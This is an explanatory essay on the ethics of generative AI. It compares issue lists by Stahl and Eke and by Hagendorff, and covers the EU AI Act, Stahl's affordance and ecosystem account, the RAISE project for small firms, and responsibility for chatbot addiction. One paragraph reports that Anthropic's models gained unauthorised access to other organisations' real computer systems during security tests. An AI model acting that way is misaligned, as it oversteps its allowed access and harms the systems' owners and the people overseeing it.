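A researcher can build a list of ethical issues from what scholars have already written about the technology, instead of starting from a list of values. In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff (2024) narrowed 1,120 search results to 162 documents and added 17 more, mostly from reference lists. He read these paragraph by paragraph and created a new label whenever he found a new ethical argument, principle or risk. After merging similar labels, he had 378 issues in 19 topics, and he ranked the topics by number of mentions. Fairness came first, followed by safety,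 harmful content, hallucinations and privacy.

This approach is good at finding problems specific to the technology. The 93 issues include neither hallucination nor "jailbreaking", which means wording prompts to get around a model's safeguards. All four source lists are older than ChatGPT. Stahl and Eke discuss hallucination only as an open question, while Hagendorff ranks it fourth.

A list of values can include things that scholars overlook. Hagendorff found that the literature neglects animals, but Stahl and Eke had to consider animal welfare because it is on Brey's checklist. Stahl and Eke also had to look for a benefit on every issue, whereas the documents in Hagendorff's review dealt mostly with harms. He admits that this may be partly because his search terms included "risk" but no word for benefits.

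The number of mentions does not measure how serious a problem is. A single article can mention an issue several times, and Hagendorff warns that authors repeat one another until a risk seems better established than it is. Many say, for example, that language models leak personal information, although a study he cites found the models poor at linking such information to particular people. His ranking is evidence of what scholars were discussing up to the beginning of 2024, and Stahl and Eke's scores are evidence of what two informed people expected. Neither measures how much harm generative AI does. Where they agree, as they do about the importance of bias, each supports the other only mildly, because ethicists learn from the same literature.

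The length of such a list does not mean much either. *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (2025), another review, lists 130 issues in 17 themes. Some of the difference from Hagendorff's 378 must come from the choice of studies, and some probably from how finely the researchers divided what they read. None of these totals, whether 93, 130 or 378, should be taken as the number of ethical problems in generative AI.

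### Beyond immediate effects

Stahl and Eke scored only immediate effects, so they left out artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. But they allowed that its effects, and the philosophical questions it raises, might matter more than anything they scored.

It is difficult to call the list comprehensive when Stahl and Eke think the most important matter may lie outside it. Still, there is a respectable case for the boundary. De Jong describes the objection that ethicists who treat hypothetical scenarios as actual problems neglect more pressing ones, and Hagendorff thinks some of the literature on advanced AI does this.

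The comparison with DeepMind's list could not have exposed this gap, because Weidinger and colleagues also left out superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and any risk that depended on abilities several years away. OpenAI's system card was a better place to look. It lists "risky emergent behaviors" among the safety challenges of GPT-4, and more than 50 outside experts had helped the company examine the model, but Stahl and Eke used only its figure with the example prompts.

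A more practical gap has opened since then because developers now use language models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Hagendorff noted in 2024 that the ethics literature rarely considered such agents. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests, and judged their behaviour misaligned.

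In most of the applications Stahl and Eke describe, ChatGPT affects the world through people who read its words or hear its voice. An AI agent can delete a company's records without persuading or deceiving anyone. An analyst who reasons only from ChatGPT's skill in conversation would not expect this kind of harm. It weakens Stahl and Eke's argument that a system that only produces language does not cause the kind of immediate harm a robot might.

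Stahl and Eke's headings can still cover agents, since they include security, control and responsibility, but the narratives and scores under them need replacing. They expected that new capabilities might change the evaluation. An update could start by adding the ability to operate other software to the features they based their analysis on. Responsibility would probably need the most rethinking, because an agent may do damage that neither its user nor its developer intended.

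## What they asked for, and how Stahl's view developed

Stahl and Eke end their paper with advice for governments, research funders and companies. They did not use their method, which lists and scores ethical issues, to choose these remedies. The advice rests on separate arguments about markets, regulation and power, so mistakes in many of the scores would not make the advice wrong, or vice versa.

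### Advice to governments, funders and companies

Stahl and Eke want governments to consider the benefits of generative AI as well as its harms, and who receives each. To stop the technology from widening existing divides, governments could subsidise access or set up public access programmes. They could also use procurement and grants to steer developers towards socially useful applications. Because the technology's effects cross borders, governments also need to agree on international frameworks. Stahl and Eke add that a lasting response may require rethinking the economic system that produced ChatGPT, but they do not say what should replace it. They describe this system with Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism", meaning an economy in which companies profit from data about people's behaviour.

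Subsidies do not fully address the forecast on digital divides, which was that benefits would be unequal even with free access. A subsidy can provide only that access, so governments would also have to help people use the system well to narrow the gap. The closest Stahl and Eke come to recommending this is a call for educational initiatives, which they address to funders.

They also ask funders to pay for wider participation, both in studies like their own and in the development of generative AI. They want more research on remedies, including open and transparent models that avoid some of the limitations of proprietary ones. But they also point out that OpenAI may be able to trace fraud and other illegal uses because ChatGPT runs centrally, and that stand-alone systems could make such uses easier. A model that anyone can download and run is a stand-alone system, so funders would have to weigh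 easier scrutiny and wider access against weaker control over misuse. Stahl and Eke do not discuss how funders should do this.

Stahl and Eke want companies to consider ethics early, through review boards and risk assessments, and to make bias testing a standard part of training a model. They also want companies to assess a system's likely impact before releasing it, to weigh benefits against concerns even when the risk seems low, and to choose prices and terms of access that do not exclude underserved communities.

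### Profit and concentration

Fair pricing may reduce a company's revenue, and Stahl and Eke had little confidence that companies would put such aims first. When they wrote, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's profit-making subsidiary. They thought this structure might help preserve the original aim of making AI widely available, but OpenAI had also partnered with Microsoft and begun to charge for its better service. Stahl and Eke expected such corporate arrangements to influence many of the ethical issues, especially those concerning inclusion and social cohesion.

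They also worried that a few large companies dominate the industry. These companies are unlikely to want to change a structure that benefits them, even when they work with legislators on rules for AI. They will concentrate on their most profitable markets, and the harms may then fall on places where they do little business.

Stahl and Eke call it "naïve" to expect industry to solve the ethical problems. But they think nobody can solve them without industry, because public policy and research funding will achieve little if the organisations that develop the models ignore ethics. A company's public promise cannot replace regulation, but it can at least remind people in a heated debate that some companies accept duties beyond making a profit.

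This reasoning about incentives is convincing, but it supports some of the recommendations better than others. If companies pursue profit, governments have good reason to regulate them and encourage competition. The same premise makes it doubtful that companies will adopt generous prices just because Stahl and Eke ask them to.

### What the law now requires

The European Union has since made some of this advice compulsory. Stahl and Eke cited the 2021 draft of its AI Act, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of such models to keep technical documentation, which covers energy use, and to publish a summary of the training data. They must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it.

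Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as those to health, safety and fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

The duties for the most powerful models resemble the impact assessments that Stahl and Eke recommended, and the threat of fines addresses some of their doubts about voluntary action. But the Act is mainly about risk, and it does not oblige developers to weigh benefits against harms or to offer poorer users a lower price. Foreign companies must follow it when they sell in the EU, but it is still the law of one region and falls short of the international framework Stahl and Eke wanted.

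### Where the ethical issues come from

Recommendations of this kind rest on the assumption that one can tell what causes a problem and who can change it. Two years after the ChatGPT assessment, Stahl (2025) took up that assumption in *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT* by asking what makes ChatGPT, or a particular use of it, good or bad.

One candidate is the user, since Immanuel Kant would judge the action by the user's motive and Aristotle by the user's character. Stahl thinks this cannot be the whole answer, because people's moral judgements about ChatGPT also depend heavily on what the system can do. He also rejects the tool alone as the answer, because a student can use ChatGPT to write program code and cheat on an assignment, while an aid organisation can use the same tool to write code for a relief system.

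Stahl argues this point only briefly. People's judgements show what they take into account, but those judgements could be mistaken. He also describes consequentialism, the view that an action's results make it right or wrong, but does not explain why we should look beyond results. A consequentialist could say that good and bad lie in the results, and that user and tool matter only as causes. Stahl need not deny this, because he believes that each of the main ethical theories captures something true. In practice the disagreement is small, because anyone who wants to change the results has to know how user and tool produce them together.

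He describes that combination using the concept of an affordance, a possible use that an object offers a particular user. The psychologist James J. Gibson, who introduced the term, gave the example of a flat, rigid surface at knee height. An adult can sit on it, but a small child or a dog may not be able to, so whether it works as a seat depends on both the surface and the user. Similarly, ChatGPT may ease one person's loneliness by giving them something to talk to, and deepen another's by taking the place of friends.

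Stahl then argues that what an object can be used for depends on the context as well as on the user and the object. A bicycle is a means of transport for an adult who knows what the pedals are for and has a road to ride on. A Stone Age adult would not recognise this use, and a modern cyclist could not ride the bicycle through a swamp. In the same way, students can use ChatGPT to cheat only where teachers judge them by work they are supposed to do themselves, and it can infringe intellectual property only where the law treats texts as property.

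He calls these surroundings the AI ecosystem, meaning the linked people, organisations, technologies, laws and markets involved in making and using AI. He had already applied the idea to AI in *Responsible innovation ecosystems* (Stahl, 2021). Stahl and Eke also mentioned it briefly, suggesting that the question of who is responsible for an effect becomes one of how to structure the ecosystem.

### A university that bans ChatGPT

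Stahl's main practical example is a university that declares the use of ChatGPT to be cheating and threatens students with heavy penalties. The rule becomes part of the ecosystem. Students come to see ChatGPT as a way to cheat, staff watch for students using it that way, and the university finds its view confirmed. Another university could present ChatGPT as a way for students to achieve more, and show them how to make their own intellectual contribution clear. Its students would then see ChatGPT mainly as something that helps them with their work.

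Stahl makes the same point about employment. Policymakers who focus on keeping existing jobs will see ChatGPT as a threat to journalists and programmers, while those who focus on relieving these workers of tedious tasks will see it as a tool that makes them more productive. He means that the people who respond to a problem also help to shape it, not that both views are equally good.

A university's policy can change which uses students notice and which break a rule, but it has less influence on some of the harm. Stahl mentions that cheating may put people into positions they cannot fill, and a student who lets ChatGPT do all the thinking runs that risk with or without the university's permission. Stahl also gives no evidence that bans make students more likely to see ChatGPT as a means of cheating. Researchers could test this by comparing students' attitudes at universities with different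 rules, before and after the rules came in. Stahl himself calls for empirical work on how ecosystems influence affordances.

He concludes that governance should be "tentative", meaning open to experiment and learning. Anyone who intervenes in an ecosystem changes the conditions they are responding to, so they should plan from the start to study the effects of the intervention, including unexpected ones. For instance, a university could allow ChatGPT in some courses for a term, compare those students' results in supervised examinations with results from other courses, and revise its policy.

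This is good advice for rules that are easy to reverse. It is harder to follow when a mistake would do lasting damage, or when people need to know well in advance what the law will require. In a project Stahl was leading at the time, small companies listed "regulatory certainty" among their needs, which a government that keeps revising its rules cannot easily provide.

### Harms that nobody chooses

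The concept of an affordance works best for things a user sees and decides to do, such as cheating. Stahl accepts this limit and treats ethical concerns as affordances only when the user is aware of them. He assumes a technically literate user who knows about most of these concerns.

Many users know less than that. In the experiment with electronic books, the chatbot steered customers towards sponsored titles, and a customer who does not notice the steering cannot count it among the chatbot's possible uses. Stahl could reply that the seller is also a user and knows about this use. He could also drop the requirement that users be aware of a possible use, since Gibson regarded affordances as facts about the environment.

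Even with both changes, the affordance does not help explain some harms. The electricity a data centre consumes and the low pay of data labellers are part of making and running ChatGPT, not uses of it. The ecosystem includes energy supply and labour markets, so Stahl can still account for these harms through it alone.

Dependence on chatbots is a harm that users do not intend, although they may notice it later. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts in which users called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. The researchers, including Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the university, concluded that the chatbots' design could be partly to blame. People who post about addiction are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common the problem is.

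If design is partly to blame, someone has to answer for the design. The idea of an ecosystem can make this harder, because the more people and institutions it includes, the more easily each can blame another. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* criticises technology companies for doing this. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a US Senate hearing that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and trust them to use AI responsibly.

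*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) offers a more definite way to assign responsibility. AI companies cannot fully control what a chatbot writes, but they keep some control over it after release and can monitor how people use it. The paper argues that this makes them morally responsible when that use leads to harm.

Stahl could accept this argument, since he says that individuals still have agency when one studies the ecosystem around them. But no principle in his 2025 paper leads to it. The paper explains why many people can influence an outcome but leaves open how much responsibility each of them should bear. His work with small companies and on addiction goes further.

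### Small companies with little control

From December 2023 to May 2025, Stahl led RAISE, a project on the responsible use of generative AI by small and medium-sized companies in the UK and Africa. The team included Eke and Trilateral Research, the firm where David Wright had written the EIA framework. *Responsible Generative AI for SMEs in the UK and Africa* (Ochang, Stahl and colleagues, 2024) contains the first version of the project's guidelines. The guidelines start from the fact that small companies rarely employ specialists in responsible AI and often have to use AI tools on terms set by others.

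Such a company is in the middle of the ecosystem. If it uses a large developer's model to advise its own customers, it is responsible for offering the service but cannot inspect the model's training data. The RAISE project's *Small and medium enterprises will use generative AI* (2024), a policy brief based partly on interviews with 23 people at nine companies, reports that small companies have limited power to question or negotiate over the AI products they are offered. In addition to guidelines, the brief therefore calls for support to help small companies take part in setting technical standards, and for strong competition regulation, citing the enhanced role that a 2024 British law gave the Competition and Markets Authority.

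The request for competition regulation is a practical response to the earlier worry about concentration. The EU requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models, which addresses the same imbalance but gives little direct help to a company that does business only in Kenya.

RAISE also tested one of the 2023 recommendations, that companies should assess the impact of their systems. In January 2025, representatives of eight small companies met in Nottingham and tried three existing assessment tools, from the British government, Microsoft and the European Commission's expert group on AI. According to the project's *Responsible Generative AI for SMEs in UK and Africa Co-Creation Workshop Report*, they found the British tool dry, intimidating and written for large corporations. They thought it could leave a company with a long list of tasks and no guidance on how to carry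 them out. It seemed most relevant to companies that had never considered the risks of AI, which were also the least likely to use the tool.

The participants were more positive about the other two. The paper version of the European tool led to useful discussions, and Microsoft's made people think about a wide range of risks, though it too could overwhelm a small company. Eight companies are a small sample, but their difficulties suggest that small companies may struggle to follow the advice to carry out impact assessments. Wright's framework and the list of 93 issues also require time and broad knowledge, so a company with five employees would probably need a much shorter version.

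By the end of the project, the team had carried out 12 case studies. Responsible AI UK, the programme that funded the project, reports on its page *RAISE* that the participating companies became more aware of ethical and legal questions and that one wrote a privacy policy and terms of use as a result. This evidence is modest because it comes from the funder and the companies had agreed to take part. Whether the guidelines would change other companies' behaviour is uncertain. Responsible AI UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025) warns that the growing number of such tools does not necessarily lead to more responsible AI, and that there is little evidence of how people use them.

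One finding from RAISE does support the argument about ecosystems. Responsible AI UK's *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025) records that some African customers seemed to prefer language models from outside Africa, while others rejected dominant Western technology as neocolonial and looked for local products. How these customers value a model depends partly on where it comes from and the history they associate with it, which a study of its technical features alone would miss.

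### Responsibility for addiction

In *Big tech, the state, or you?*, Stahl, Ali and colleagues (2026) ask who is responsible if people become addicted to generative AI. They review early evidence of problematic use and compare it with addictions to substances and to activities such as gaming. Stahl explained the argument for a general audience in an article for The Conversation, which later appeared on the South African site Stuff. In it, he acknowledges that generative AI is not formally recognised as addictive and that some researchers prefer the term "problematic use".

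The proposal divides responsibility among four groups:

- governments and regulators can require labels, restrict advertising, apply liability law and pay for research;
- technology companies can use their data to find out which features encourage or reduce addiction;
- researchers can collect and interpret the evidence that a legal or political debate needs;
- civil society organisations, such as patient groups, can support users and give early warning of problems.

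Stahl and colleagues give the companies a key role because the companies stand to gain the most. In the Stuff article, Stahl adds that companies hold the user data and would profit from addiction, since it increases the time people spend with their products. Users have some responsibility for controlling their behaviour, but he points out that appeals to moderation have not been enough with other addictions. Societies still restrict the sale and advertising of tobacco and alcohol, although the dangers are well known.

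This answers much of the objection that the ecosystem blurs responsibility. Stahl still says that no group can solve the problem alone, but he now gives each group specific tasks and explains why one should do more than the rest. His two reasons (knowledge and profit) overlap with the argument in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, which relies on the companies' control and ability to monitor use.

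The division is clearer about who should act in future than about who should pay for harm already done, which courts have to decide case by case. *The Invisible Hand of AI Addiction* (Chestnut Health Systems, 2026) describes a case in which a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube on 25 March 2026. A 20-year-old woman had argued that the deliberate design of Instagram and YouTube made her addicted and seriously damaged her mental health. Stahl asks whether similar reasoning could apply to generative AI, and says it matters a great deal whether a company knew its product was addictive and used this to its advantage.

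Much of the evidence on that point would be in the companies' own records, so researchers cannot do the work Stahl asks of them unless the companies share their data. A company that profits from heavy use has little reason to do so. Stahl's comparison with the tobacco industry, which publicly denied what it knew about smoking, suggests that regulators will need the power to demand the data.
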